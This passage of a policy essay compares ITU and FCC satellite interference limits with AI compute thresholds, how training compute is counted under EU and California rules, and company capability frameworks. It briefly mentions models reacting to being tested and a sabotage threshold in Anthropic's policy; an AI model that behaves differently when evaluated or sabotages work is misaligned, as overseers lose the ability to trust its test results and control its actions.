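Constellations such as SpaceX's Starlink are harder to fit into this scheme because their satellites move. A home dish pointed at a geostationary satellite picks up faint interference from a constellation nearly all the time, and a much stronger burst when one of the constellation's satellites passes close to the line between the dish and its own satellite.

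The limits in Article 22 of the Radio Regulations use a quantity called equivalent power flux-density, or EPFD:

EPFD = Σ PFDᵢ × G(φᵢ) / Gmax

PFDᵢ is the power that satellite i delivers to each square metre of ground, and φᵢ is the angle between that satellite and the direction the dish points. G(φᵢ) is the dish's gain at that angle, and Gmax is its gain straight ahead. The sum covers every satellite in the constellation that is visible from the dish.

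Suppose ten satellites each deliver 4 × 10^-16 watts per square metre, all from directions in which the dish is a thousandth as sensitive as it is straight ahead. Each contributes 4 × 10^-19, so the EPFD is 4 × 10^-18 watts per square metre, or −174 dB(W/m²).

Transfinite's *Resolution 770 After WRC-23*, a technical note by an engineering firm, describes how governments arrived at the limits they adopted in 2000. Engineers assembled a set of real geostationary links and calculated how often rain would weaken each one. The companies planning constellations then proposed limits on the total EPFD. The engineers combined these limits with the rain calculations to find how much of each link's lost time would be due to interference. A proposal was kept if every reference link passed and the proposal was "acceptable to all", so the limits were partly negotiated.

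Every satellite link fails occasionally, mostly because of rain, and its designers allow for some downtime. The protection criterion behind this work, from a 2002 ITU recommendation, lets time-varying interference from other satellite networks cause at most 10% of that allowed downtime. A link designed to work 99.9% of the time may fail for 8.8 hours a year, so such interference may account for about 53 minutes.

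That allowance covers all the constellations together, so setting a limit for each one required a guess at how many there would be. According to ITU's *Resolution 76 (Rev.WRC-23)* (2023), the limits for a single constellation assume an "effective number" of 3.5. Dividing 53 minutes by 3.5 gives each constellation about 15 minutes a year.

The published limits show the same division. These are some of the figures for a 60 cm dish at around 11 GHz, measured in any 40 kHz of spectrum:

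| | All constellations together | One constellation |
|---|---|---|
| Level that EPFD must stay within for 90% of the time | −168.6 dB(W/m²) | −174 dB(W/m²) |
| Level that EPFD must stay within for 99% of the time | −165.3 dB(W/m²) | −170.8 dB(W/m²) |
| Share of time EPFD may exceed −165.3 dB(W/m²) | 1% | 0.27% |
| Share of time EPFD may exceed −160.4 dB(W/m²) | 0.03% | 0.009% |

The limits in the first two rows differ by about 5.4 dB, a factor of 3.5 in power. In the last two rows, the permitted time differs by a factor of 3.3 to 3.7. This makes sense because faint interference from several constellations is present at once, so its power adds up. Strong bursts are short and rarely coincide, so their durations add up instead.

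The 3.5 is a forecast and could be wrong. In its resolution, the ITU expects the number of constellations sharing a frequency to stay small, because they also have to avoid interfering with one another. If seven constellations each used the full allowance, the faint interference could reach twice the permitted total. Governments must keep the total within its limit, but they have no agreed way to calculate that total. In the 2023 version of the resolution, the ITU asks engineers to produce a method, preferably by 30 July 2027.

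### The FCC replaces the limits

SpaceX petitioned the FCC to review these limits, and the commission opened a proceeding on 28 April 2025. Early in 2026 its staff let SpaceX and then Amazon exceed the limits over the United States. On 30 April 2026 all three commissioners voted to replace the limits there, according to the FCC's news release. The FCC puts the possible benefit at more than $2 billion (FCC, 2026). The new rules took effect on 13 July, except for two provisions that the FCC delayed indefinitely.

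The order, which Federal Register (2026) summarises, criticises the old derivation step by step. It reports objections that the engineers of the 1990s used methods meant for short bursts to set limits on constant interference, overestimated how much rain weakens signals, and included reference links that were already too weak to work reliably. The limits are also much stricter in the upper part of one band than in the lower part, and many commenters saw no technical reason for the difference. Many satellite links now use adaptive coding and modulation, so they slow down in bad conditions instead of failing.

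A constellation operator is now supposed to negotiate with each geostationary operator. Where they have no agreement, the constellation has to meet these criteria:

- It may reduce the average data rate of an adaptive link by at most 3%.
- It may increase the time a link is unavailable by at most 0.1 percentage points.
- For links that can't adapt, such as television broadcasts, interference must stay at or below −10.5 dB relative to the noise, or about 9% of it, for 80% of the time.
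- Its satellites may not transmit to a place when they appear within 3 degrees of the geostationary arc.

The FCC said the old limits "categorically restricted an input", whereas the new criteria focus on the service that customers receive. An applicant calculates the effect on 328 reference links in advance, so the new criteria don't need the live monitoring that the abandoned interference temperature plan would have required.

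The main evidence came from SpaceX. In one of its tests, Starlink came within 4 degrees of the geostationary arc and served an area with eight beams on the same frequency, when the old limits effectively allowed one. A geostationary operator's ordinary dish lost less than 0.1 dB of signal quality on average, or under about 0.7% of its data rate. Four other test campaigns had similar results. SpaceX stood to gain from the outcome, tested only one of the two bands, and measured near the centre of the geostationary beam, where the wanted signal is strongest. But none of its opponents submitted interference measurements.

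The opponents relied on simulations and arguments about their customers. Eutelsat, a geostationary operator that also objected to averaging, pointed out that a business could lose 13.62% of its data rate for 1% of the day, or about 15 minutes. Averaged over the day, that loss is 0.14%, far below the 3% limit. The FCC answered that the example combined several unlikely events and that the operator could give such a customer a better dish.

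The two approaches differ most for very reliable links. For a link built to work 99.99% of the time, the 2002 recommendation allows interference from all other systems to cause about five minutes of outage a year. The FCC's criterion could allow a single constellation to cause 8.8 hours. The FCC expects the real effect to be far smaller, because a constellation must limit its interference enough to protect the most sensitive reference link, and reliable links use antennas that pick up less from the side. That is plausible, but the real effect depends on how well the reference links represent the equipment people use.

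The order has no equivalent of the 3.5. The FCC declined to limit the total from several constellations because nobody had submitted a study showing the need for such a limit or proposed a figure. With four constellations at the full 0.1%, a sensitive link could in principle lose 35 hours a year. The FCC thinks simple multiplication exaggerates the problem, for the same reason that ITU expected few constellations. It may return to the question.

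The old limits still apply outside the United States. As under Article 21, a country can allow stronger signals only on its own territory, so a constellation has to reduce its power at the border. Governments are studying the limits again before the 2027 world conference, but they agreed in 2023 that the studies would have no regulatory consequences at that conference.

### Ligado and the one-decibel line

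In the Ligado case, the two sides disagreed about what the number was for. Ligado is the later name of LightSquared, whose plan for a cellular network near the GPS band set off the earlier dispute. In April 2020, the FCC unanimously approved a revised plan with much lower power, about 10 watts per base station.

GPS manufacturers, airlines and several federal departments had asked the FCC to protect receivers against any loss of more than 1 dB in signal-to-noise ratio. At a loss of 1 dB, noise and interference together are 10^0.1, or 1.26, times as strong as the noise alone, so the interference is about a quarter as strong as the noise. The example link in the first section, which had 5 dB to spare, would still have 4 dB after that loss.

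Supporters of the 1 dB line had good reasons for it. Engineers can apply it to any receiver, including future designs, and a receiver reaches the line before it starts to give wrong positions. GPS signals are also extremely weak on arrival, and a receiver may need its margin to cope with trees, buildings or other sources of interference.

The FCC refused to treat a 1 dB loss as a measure of harmful interference. It found no consistent link between that loss and errors in the position a receiver reports, and gave more weight to tests that had measured those errors directly. In the treaty's terms, GPS users were asking for something like a permissible level, while the FCC was deciding whether the interference would be harmful.

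Congress then asked the National Academies to review the decision. In September 2022, the review committee concluded that neither side's approach effectively mitigated the risk of harmful interference. It found that most ordinary receivers, including those in phones and certified aircraft equipment, would not suffer significant harmful interference from the network as approved. High-precision receivers, which surveyors and farmers use, were the most vulnerable, and some would suffer significant harmful interference. The committee also found that manufacturers could build receivers for any GPS use that would work alongside Ligado's network. However, Ligado's user devices could disrupt Iridium satellite terminals up to 732 metres away.

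The 1 dB threshold was too strict for most receivers, but the FCC's approach left some users exposed to interference. Better measurements narrowed the dispute to particular kinds of equipment but couldn't settle who should pay to replace old receivers.

### The origin of 10^25 and 10^26

The AI thresholds have no comparable derivation. Executive Order 14110 used 10^26 operations as a provisional figure, to apply until the Commerce Department defined the technical conditions for reporting. No known model had reached that figure when the order was issued. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first to pass it. By then the order was no longer in force, but the states copied its number.

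When European negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, the Commission explained that the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations covered the most advanced models of the day, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. The European threshold was therefore just below the compute used to train the largest models of 2023, while the American one was just above it.

Neither the order nor the Act contains a calculation that leads from a harm to a number of operations. The state laws put figures on catastrophic risk but don't connect them to 10^26, so a legislature could have written 3 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^26 beside the same definition.

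Setting the threshold near the frontier was defensible in 2023. Nobody had data on how much training compute a model needed before it could help cause a disaster, so there was nothing to derive a limit from. New abilities tended to appear first in the largest models, so it made sense to watch those. If that was the reason, the threshold should stay near the frontier, and we can check whether it has.

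### Frontier models below 10^26

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some at the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. This is a serious problem for the American state laws. If McCandlish's count matches the legal one, most of these models are not "frontier models" in California, so the duty to publish a report with each new frontier model doesn't apply to them.

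Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway. Another company with equally capable models might not, and these laws would not require it to.

The disclosure also shows how little outsiders know about training compute. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP grades each estimate by its reliability. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, Epoch AI started from a remark that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars and arrived at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a roughly ninefold range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4, also from 2025, is 1.5 × 10^26, which it labels speculative. If Anthropic's frontier models needed less than 10^26 a year later, that estimate may be too high, although Anthropic could also have become more efficient.

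### Too many models above 10^25

A lower threshold would catch these models, along with many weaker ones. In 2023 the Commission named two models above 10^25 FLOP, and by June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens more would probably pass that level in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so.

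Even a threshold of 10^26 will soon cover more models. Extrapolating from past trends, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above it by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These projections depend on the same uncertain estimates, so McCandlish's figures are a reason to treat the 2027 projection with caution.

The argument reached Congress in October 2026, when a draft federal safety bill written by Anthropic began to circulate. It would classify models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the post). On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David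 Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks objected that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed figure, and that large laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

The price of computing supports part of this. At the 2024 prices used in the previous section, 10^25 operations would cost about $12.5 million. Many start-ups can raise that much, and more will be able to as chips get cheaper.

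Anthropic's public reply defended the bill in general terms but not its 10^25 threshold. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the draft included "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". A better answer is in the draft itself, under which a model above the compute threshold could be blocked only if it also threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. But the bill uses this harm criterion for blocking, so a start-up above 10^25 could still face costs even if its model came nowhere near meeting it.

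McCandlish's disclosure also weakens Sacks's comparison. If some frontier models use less than 10^26 operations, they are less than ten times above the proposed line, and raising it to 10^26 would exempt them. Sacks is right that 10^25 covers models that are far from the frontier. Both complaints can be true because some developers train much more efficiently than others, so no single number of operations will separate capable models from mediocre ones.

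### What a fixed line means after three years

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. After three years, an ability that once took 10^26 operations takes an eighth of that, or 1.25 × 10^25. A model trained then with just under 10^26 operations falls below a reporting threshold of 10^26, but is about as capable as one that would have needed 8 × 10^26 at the start.

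Anson Ho and colleagues measured a faster rate in a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

| Compute halves every | Reduction over three years | Compute for an ability that once took 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 |
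| 12 months | 8 times | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| 8 months | 23 times | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| 5 months | 147 times | 6.8 × 10^23 |

The 10^26 figure is now a little over three years old. At the study's central estimate, a developer could now match the ability that figure originally represented using too little training compute to reach even the European threshold. The study measured how well models predict text, and dangerous abilities may not improve at the same rate. It also ended before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so the current rate could be different.

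Computing gets cheaper and budgets grow, so more developers cross a fixed reporting threshold every year. Over time, regulators receive more reports on models that have become ordinary, while more models with the ability that first worried lawmakers go unreported. Raising the threshold reduces the first problem but worsens the second.

### A number with reasons attached

Because testers have now examined many models, a legislature could follow the radio engineers' approach more closely. It would choose an ability it wants early notice of, find the least training compute any developer has used to achieve it, and then allow for progress until the next revision.

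Suppose, with invented figures, that the most efficient model to show the ability used 4 × 10^25 operations and that the legislature expects to revise the threshold in two years. If the compute needed halves every eight months, it will fall to an eighth by then, so the threshold should be 5 × 10^24. A critic who thinks progress is slower could propose a halving time of 12 months and get 10^25. Someone who distrusts the ability test could ask for a different one. Both would be disputing particular assumptions, as SpaceX and its rivals did, and new evidence could show that an assumption was wrong.

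ITU's engineers had a total allowance to divide, but no AI law limits the combined risk from all models, so an AI reporting threshold can't account for how many models there will be. A hundred models just below the threshold would go unreported, just as a single one would.

A line at 5 × 10^24 would also be low. At the prices above, a training run of that size costs about $6 million, and there could be many reports. In the earlier false-alarm example, reporting was worthwhile if more than one in 1,000 models above the line was dangerous. A short notice might pass that test at 5 × 10^24. Audits and published safety frameworks cost far more, so Sacks's objection would be correct if the same line triggered them.

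## Counting training compute

Two officials can agree on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and still disagree about whether a model has crossed it if only one of them counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data or run abandoned experiments. A legislature that sets a threshold therefore also has to specify how to count. Governments have agreed on a shared calculation for satellite constellations, but AI laws leave much of the counting to developers.

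### How the ITU checks a constellation

Nobody can measure a constellation's EPFD before launch, so the Radiocommunication Bureau calculates it. ITU (2023), the fifth version of Recommendation S.1503, describes the calculation in nearly 140 pages. Programmers can write software from this description, and different programs should give the same answer for the same inputs.

The government that files a constellation supplies its orbits and a "mask", which gives the most power that one satellite could deliver to the ground. The mask has to allow for every way the satellites might aim their beams and set their power. The government calculates it and sends it to the Bureau, whose software then does the following:

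1. It finds which of the constellation's frequencies have EPFD limits.
2. It searches for the worst case, meaning the positions of a geostationary satellite and its dish at which the constellation should cause the most interference.
3. It moves the constellation along its orbits in small steps of time and adds up the power reaching the dish at each step.
4. It compares the results with the limits. In a run of one million steps, for example, the limit of 0.009% in the previous section would allow 90 steps above −160.4 dB(W/m²).

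ITU also specifies small details that could otherwise make two programs give different results. It sets the Earth's radius at 6,378.145 km and the time for one rotation at 86,164.09054 seconds. The software accounts for the Earth's slight flattening but leaves out the pull of the Sun and Moon. Any government can run the calculation to check the effect on its own satellites, and ITU expects this to help resolve disputes with the Bureau.

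The method makes people's answers agree, but it can't guarantee that they are right. The mask comes from the government that wants the network to pass, and the procedure provides for checking it against the network's basic transmission characteristics only in a dispute. If the mask is too optimistic, everyone will calculate the same wrong result. The software also assumes that the geostationary satellite stays exactly above the equator, and ITU warns that satellites in tilted orbits could receive more interference than the software predicts. For some constellations that repeat the same track over the ground, the result is very sensitive to how the software models the orbit, so governments may supply their own figures for the orbit's drift. ITU is working on another revision.

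The same calculation can help determine whether a constellation's government must negotiate over certain large ground stations. One threshold that triggers negotiation is −174.5 dB(W/m²) in any 40 kHz for constellations at or below 2,500 km, according to Transfinite's *EPFD and Recommendation ITU-R S.1503*. ITU accepts that other methods could be suitable for these triggers, including ones that allow for tilted orbits. An AI law that only required a short notice could similarly tolerate some variation in how developers count training compute.

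### Counting from the model and from the hardware

The European Commission describes two ways to estimate training compute in its guidelines of July 2025. The first starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition as the token passes through the model. Working out how to correct the parameters takes roughly twice as much arithmetic, or about four more operations per parameter.

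This formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models use only a fraction of them for each token, so P should then be the number of active parameters. For a model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The model is well above the EU threshold of 10^25 and well below California's 10^26. If it had a trillion parameters in total and somebody mistakenly used that figure, the estimate would be 1.2 × 10^26, above both thresholds.

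The second formula starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they run, H is each chip's top speed in operations per second, and U is the share of that speed they reach. Ten thousand chips, each running at 40% of a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, would take six million seconds, or about 69 days, to train the same model.

Utilisation is easy to get wrong. In one of its examples, the Commission estimates the training compute for a model with a billion parameters from 370,000 chip-hours. It assumes 50% utilisation and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 30% utilisation, the estimate would be about 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

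The two formulas can also give different totals because some training software saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. Recalculating all of them raises the arithmetic from six operations to eight per parameter per token. The Commission doesn't require developers to count the repeated work, but an estimate from chip-hours includes it unless someone subtracts it. A model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP by the first formula could come out at 1.07 × 10^25 by the second, which is above the EU threshold.

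*Training Compute Thresholds* notes that there is no standard way to measure compute across model designs and training methods. It recommends that developers report both estimates. The Commission instead lets them use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30%, and expects them to document their assumptions. If a developer reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25. A legislature could therefore require a notice whenever the estimate plus its margin of error exceeds the threshold.

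### Adding reinforcement learning

The example so far covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then often use reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, such as programming problems. A grader scores the attempts, and further training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Generating an attempt takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and learning from it takes another six. Suppose the model with 200 billion active parameters generates 50 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from all of them. That adds 8 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13), or 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which brings the total to 1.04 × 10^26, just above California's threshold.

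If the law counted the compute used to update the model but not the compute used to generate text during training, reinforcement learning would add only 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The total would be 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold. When a company announces that a model took less than 10^26 FLOP, as McCandlish did for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, outsiders also need to know which of these calculations it used.

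Reinforcement learning makes up 77% of the compute in this example. *Training Compute Thresholds* cites an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of its R1 model's training compute after pretraining. At that share, the example model's total would be only 3 × 10^25. *Training Compute Thresholds* also describes R1 as a sign that developers may be moving more of their compute to the later stages, so compute used after pretraining is likely to matter more to the count over time.

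### What the European Commission counts

The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Under their general rule, providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This appears to include the compute used to generate attempts in reinforcement learning, although the guidelines don't mention it.

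They do cover synthetic data, which is training material that an AI model has produced. If the public can't access the data, the provider must count the compute used to generate them, including data it discarded. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten. It doesn't have to count the compute used to generate publicly accessible data, which it may be unable to distinguish from other public material. Generating five trillion tokens with the example model would take about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the dataset could add either that amount or nothing to the total, depending on whether it was publicly accessible.

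Providers can leave out the compute used for tests and red-teaming, because these only diagnose what a model does. They can also leave out compute used for research that helped only by teaching their staff something, and for training auxiliary models, such as the graders used in reinforcement learning.

The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the large pretraining run as work on the same model, even after release. Suppose a provider releases a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 3 × 10^23 on each monthly update. The fourth update brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25, so the provider has to notify the Commission. A provider might dispute this, because the Act's explanatory text says cumulative compute includes work intended to improve a model "prior to deployment".

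The Commission uses a narrower count to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The usual sign is training compute above 10^23 FLOP in a model that can generate language or turn text into images or video. For this test, providers count only the compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters. If a developer used 8 × 10^22 FLOP for that and 4 × 10^22 to generate private synthetic data, its total would be 8 × 10^22 for this test but 1.2 × 10^23 by the broader count.

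### When another company modifies a model

Companies often adapt models that someone else trained. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For an original trained with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

The Commission chose a ratio because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. Under a fixed number, a company that modified a large model would be more likely to become a provider than one that changed a small model just as much.

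If a company can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, and the original is in the systemic-risk class, the company must use a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, as its threshold. In this example, a company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP for its modification would become a provider only if it didn't know the original's figure. Original developers could spare their customers this problem by publishing their compute totals.

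A company whose modification of a model in the systemic-risk class meets the one-third test must notify the Commission and take on the duties for that class. When it wrote the guidelines, the Commission expected few modifications to meet the test. The test applies to each company's modification separately, so several companies could together change a model a great deal without any of them becoming its provider.

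### California's shorter rule

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to an earlier model. A developer therefore can't leave out reinforcement learning by calling it a separate project. But the statute doesn't specify whether generating attempts or synthetic data is part of training.

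| Computing | European Commission's guidelines | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counted | Counted |
| Developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counted, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Generating public synthetic data | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Tests and red-teaming | Not counted | Not mentioned |
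| Training a grader or other auxiliary model | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Research that only taught the staff something | Not counted | Not mentioned |

California also treats companies that modify other people's models differently, because its threshold applies to a developer's own computing. A company that used 10^25 FLOP to modify the example model would exceed the European one-third threshold but fall far below the Californian one.

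California's wording can cover new training techniques without an amendment, but two honest developers could read it differently and report different totals for identical work. The European list is clearer for the techniques it names. The Commission acknowledges that it can't list everything and may change the exclusions as technology develops.

### Distillation and reused models

In distillation, developers train a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The Commission doesn't require them to count the compute that trained the teacher, but they must count the compute used to generate the outputs if those are private synthetic data.

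Suppose a teacher model with 200 billion active parameters, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, generates 10 trillion tokens to train a student model with 20 billion parameters. Generating the tokens takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training the student takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the student's total is 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP. This total excludes the 2 × 10^26 FLOP used to train the teacher, even though the quality of the student's training data depends on that training.

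A legal count that starts with the student model leaves out the teacher's compute, which makes the count a weaker sign of the student's ability. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani et al., 2025) gives a formula that predicts a student's performance from the compute budget and how the developer divides it between teacher and student.

If a regulator added the teacher's whole total to every student's, a model small enough to run on a phone would have a larger total than its teacher, and one teacher can train dozens of students. The regulator could instead ask the developer to name the teacher and state its training compute on a separate line of the notice. Officials would then know that a small model had learned from a very large one, without having to treat the two alike.

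The Commission counts the compute used to train an existing model when a developer copies, averages or merges that model's parameters, but not when a developer only trains on its outputs. A company that builds on a published model may be unable to find out how much compute was used to train it. The Commission provides a substitute figure for the one-third test but none for this calculation.

### Discarded work

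Large training projects produce a lot of work that never reaches the finished model. The Commission's count of training compute excludes failed experiments in generating synthetic data if the developer discards all the results. The count can therefore depend on whether a developer regards a poor batch of data as a failed experiment or as the rejected part of a successful one.

The guidelines don't mention interrupted training runs. Suppose engineers notice a fault 60% of the way through a run, return to a copy saved at 50% and finish the run from there. The chips have done 110% of the planned work, but the discarded 10% has no effect on the finished model. For the example model, an estimate from chip-hours would give 2.64 × 10^25 FLOP, while an estimate from the tokens that shaped the final parameters would give 2.4 × 10^25. The general rule suggests leaving out the lost work. The difference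 is within the 30% margin, so it would matter only for a model near the threshold.

### Computing done while a model is in use

Running a model also takes compute. The example model needs about 4 × 10^11 operations to write one token. If it wrote a trillion tokens a day for customers, it would use as much compute in 60 days as in all of pretraining.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys the EU's threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging non-statutory code, and finds that none of them attaches a duty to the computing a model does when it answers. California's definition doesn't mention this computing either, although more of it can raise a model's ability. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might require only 10^24 in a model that does more computing per answer.

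If all this computing were added to the training total, the total would mostly measure popularity. Like a count of users, it could miss a powerful model that a company kept for itself.

The compute spent on one task is more informative, but it would be too small to notice in a combined total. If the example model made 1,000 attempts at a problem and wrote a million tokens each time, it would perform about 4 × 10^20 operations. That much compute could make a real difference to the answer, but it is only 1/60,000 of the pretraining compute. A reporting form would therefore need a separate entry for the most compute a developer lets its model spend on one task.

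Even then, training and use overlap. A developer may save the answers its model gives to customers and train the next version on them. Those answers become private synthetic data, but the guidelines don't explain whether the developer must go back and count the compute that produced them. *Training Compute Thresholds* describes the boundary between training and deployment as "rapidly dissolving".

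### What a common method would need

The radio method works because governments file the inputs to the calculation as well as the result they want. A European AI notice contains the compute total and a description of how the provider estimated it. For an official to repeat the calculation, the notice would also have to list the active parameters, the tokens used at each stage of training, the tokens generated as training data, and the number, type and running time of the chips.

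A common method would then need fixed conventions, as S.1503 has for the Earth's radius. These could include counting two operations per active parameter for each token a model generates and six for each token it trains on, with more exact formulas for designs these figures don't fit. The Commission already counts all floating-point operations equally, whatever their numerical precision. California's threshold also covers integer operations, so the Commission and California would have to agree on whether to count those.

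S.1503 includes procedures for testing the accuracy of new software. A method for counting AI training compute could similarly have published examples with agreed answers, so that developers could check their calculations. The Commission has made a start with estimates for eight models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, but none of these calculations has a separate term for reinforcement learning or synthetic data, which cause much of the uncertainty.

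Training techniques change faster than satellite orbits, so the method would also need a rule for techniques its drafters didn't foresee. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to changing a released model's parameters, unless it meets clear criteria for exclusion. It says that writing a separate rule for every technique is impractical, because new ones may appear within a year. The ITU has revised S.1503 every five to eight years, which would be too slow for AI.

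Secrecy is a harder obstacle, because many AI developers keep their parameter and token counts from competitors. A regulator could do the calculation in confidence, but rivals and researchers could not repeat it, whereas other governments can rerun the Bureau's check on a constellation. The regulator would also depend on what the developer told it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) says that existing regimes rely on self-reported figures and that chips that securely meter their own work still need research.

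Governments could share a counting method without agreeing on a threshold. A developer would calculate one total and compare it with the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and California's threshold of 10^26. Each report should also state which version of the method the developer used. If a later version began to count the compute used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning, the example model's total would rise from 8.4 × 10^25 to 1.04 × 10^26, and officials would need the version number to know that the model hadn't changed.

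## Measuring what a model can do

Even an exact count of training compute can't show whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Tests come closer, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use them to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. A legislature could make similar tests a second trigger for reporting, after compute, if the law allows a wide margin for error. Test results are too unreliable to be the only trigger, because a score depends heavily on how the tester runs the test and sometimes on how the model reacts to being tested.

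### The companies' capability thresholds

Toh and Jain (2026) observe in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that all three companies have frameworks with levels of ability that trigger stronger security and tighter controls on use. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. A model has "High" capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The company also sets alert levels for its tests to warn it before a model reaches a threshold.

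Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, has four thresholds:

- **Known weapons.** The model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage.
- **Novel weapons.** A well-funded team could use the model for work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. "Otherwise" here means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.
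- **Sabotage.** People rely on the model so much, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe.
- **Automated research.** The model could replace large, top-tier research teams or dramatically speed up their work.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits to keeping certain protections, including software that blocks dangerous requests, for models that cross the weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic also recommends that every developer past a threshold make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely, but it doesn't unconditionally commit to making one itself.

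### From the wording to a test

For now, Anthropic applies the automated research threshold only to AI research, which it finds easier to assess than other fields. It considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (which it defines as within a factor of five), or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research.

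"Dramatically" means that progress is twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would have expected and the fastest rate it saw, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to research. If a normal year's gains from more compute and better methods are equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute, doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

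Anthropic needs a single scale to measure progress. It used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview under the policy, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method. An analyst can plot each model's score against its date and look for a bend in the line.

But a bend in the trend doesn't show what caused it. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after about April 2024 as in the two years before. Developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning around that time, so a new training method can nearly double the rate by itself. Anthropic's policy therefore also has the condition that automation plausibly explains much of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff have to judge whether it does, because this can't be determined from a benchmark.

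Anthropic says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of the policy. These thresholds can therefore have consequences inside a company, but another developer couldn't tell from the wording whether a legal duty applied to it. Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter requirements, might be sensible. A reporting trigger would be one of these and would need a more mechanical test.

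### Perplexity

OpenAI's leaders have proposed judging a model's capability by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November that developers should compare their models this way and use perplexity in shared safety standards. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to AI capability and to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they call perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" but don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

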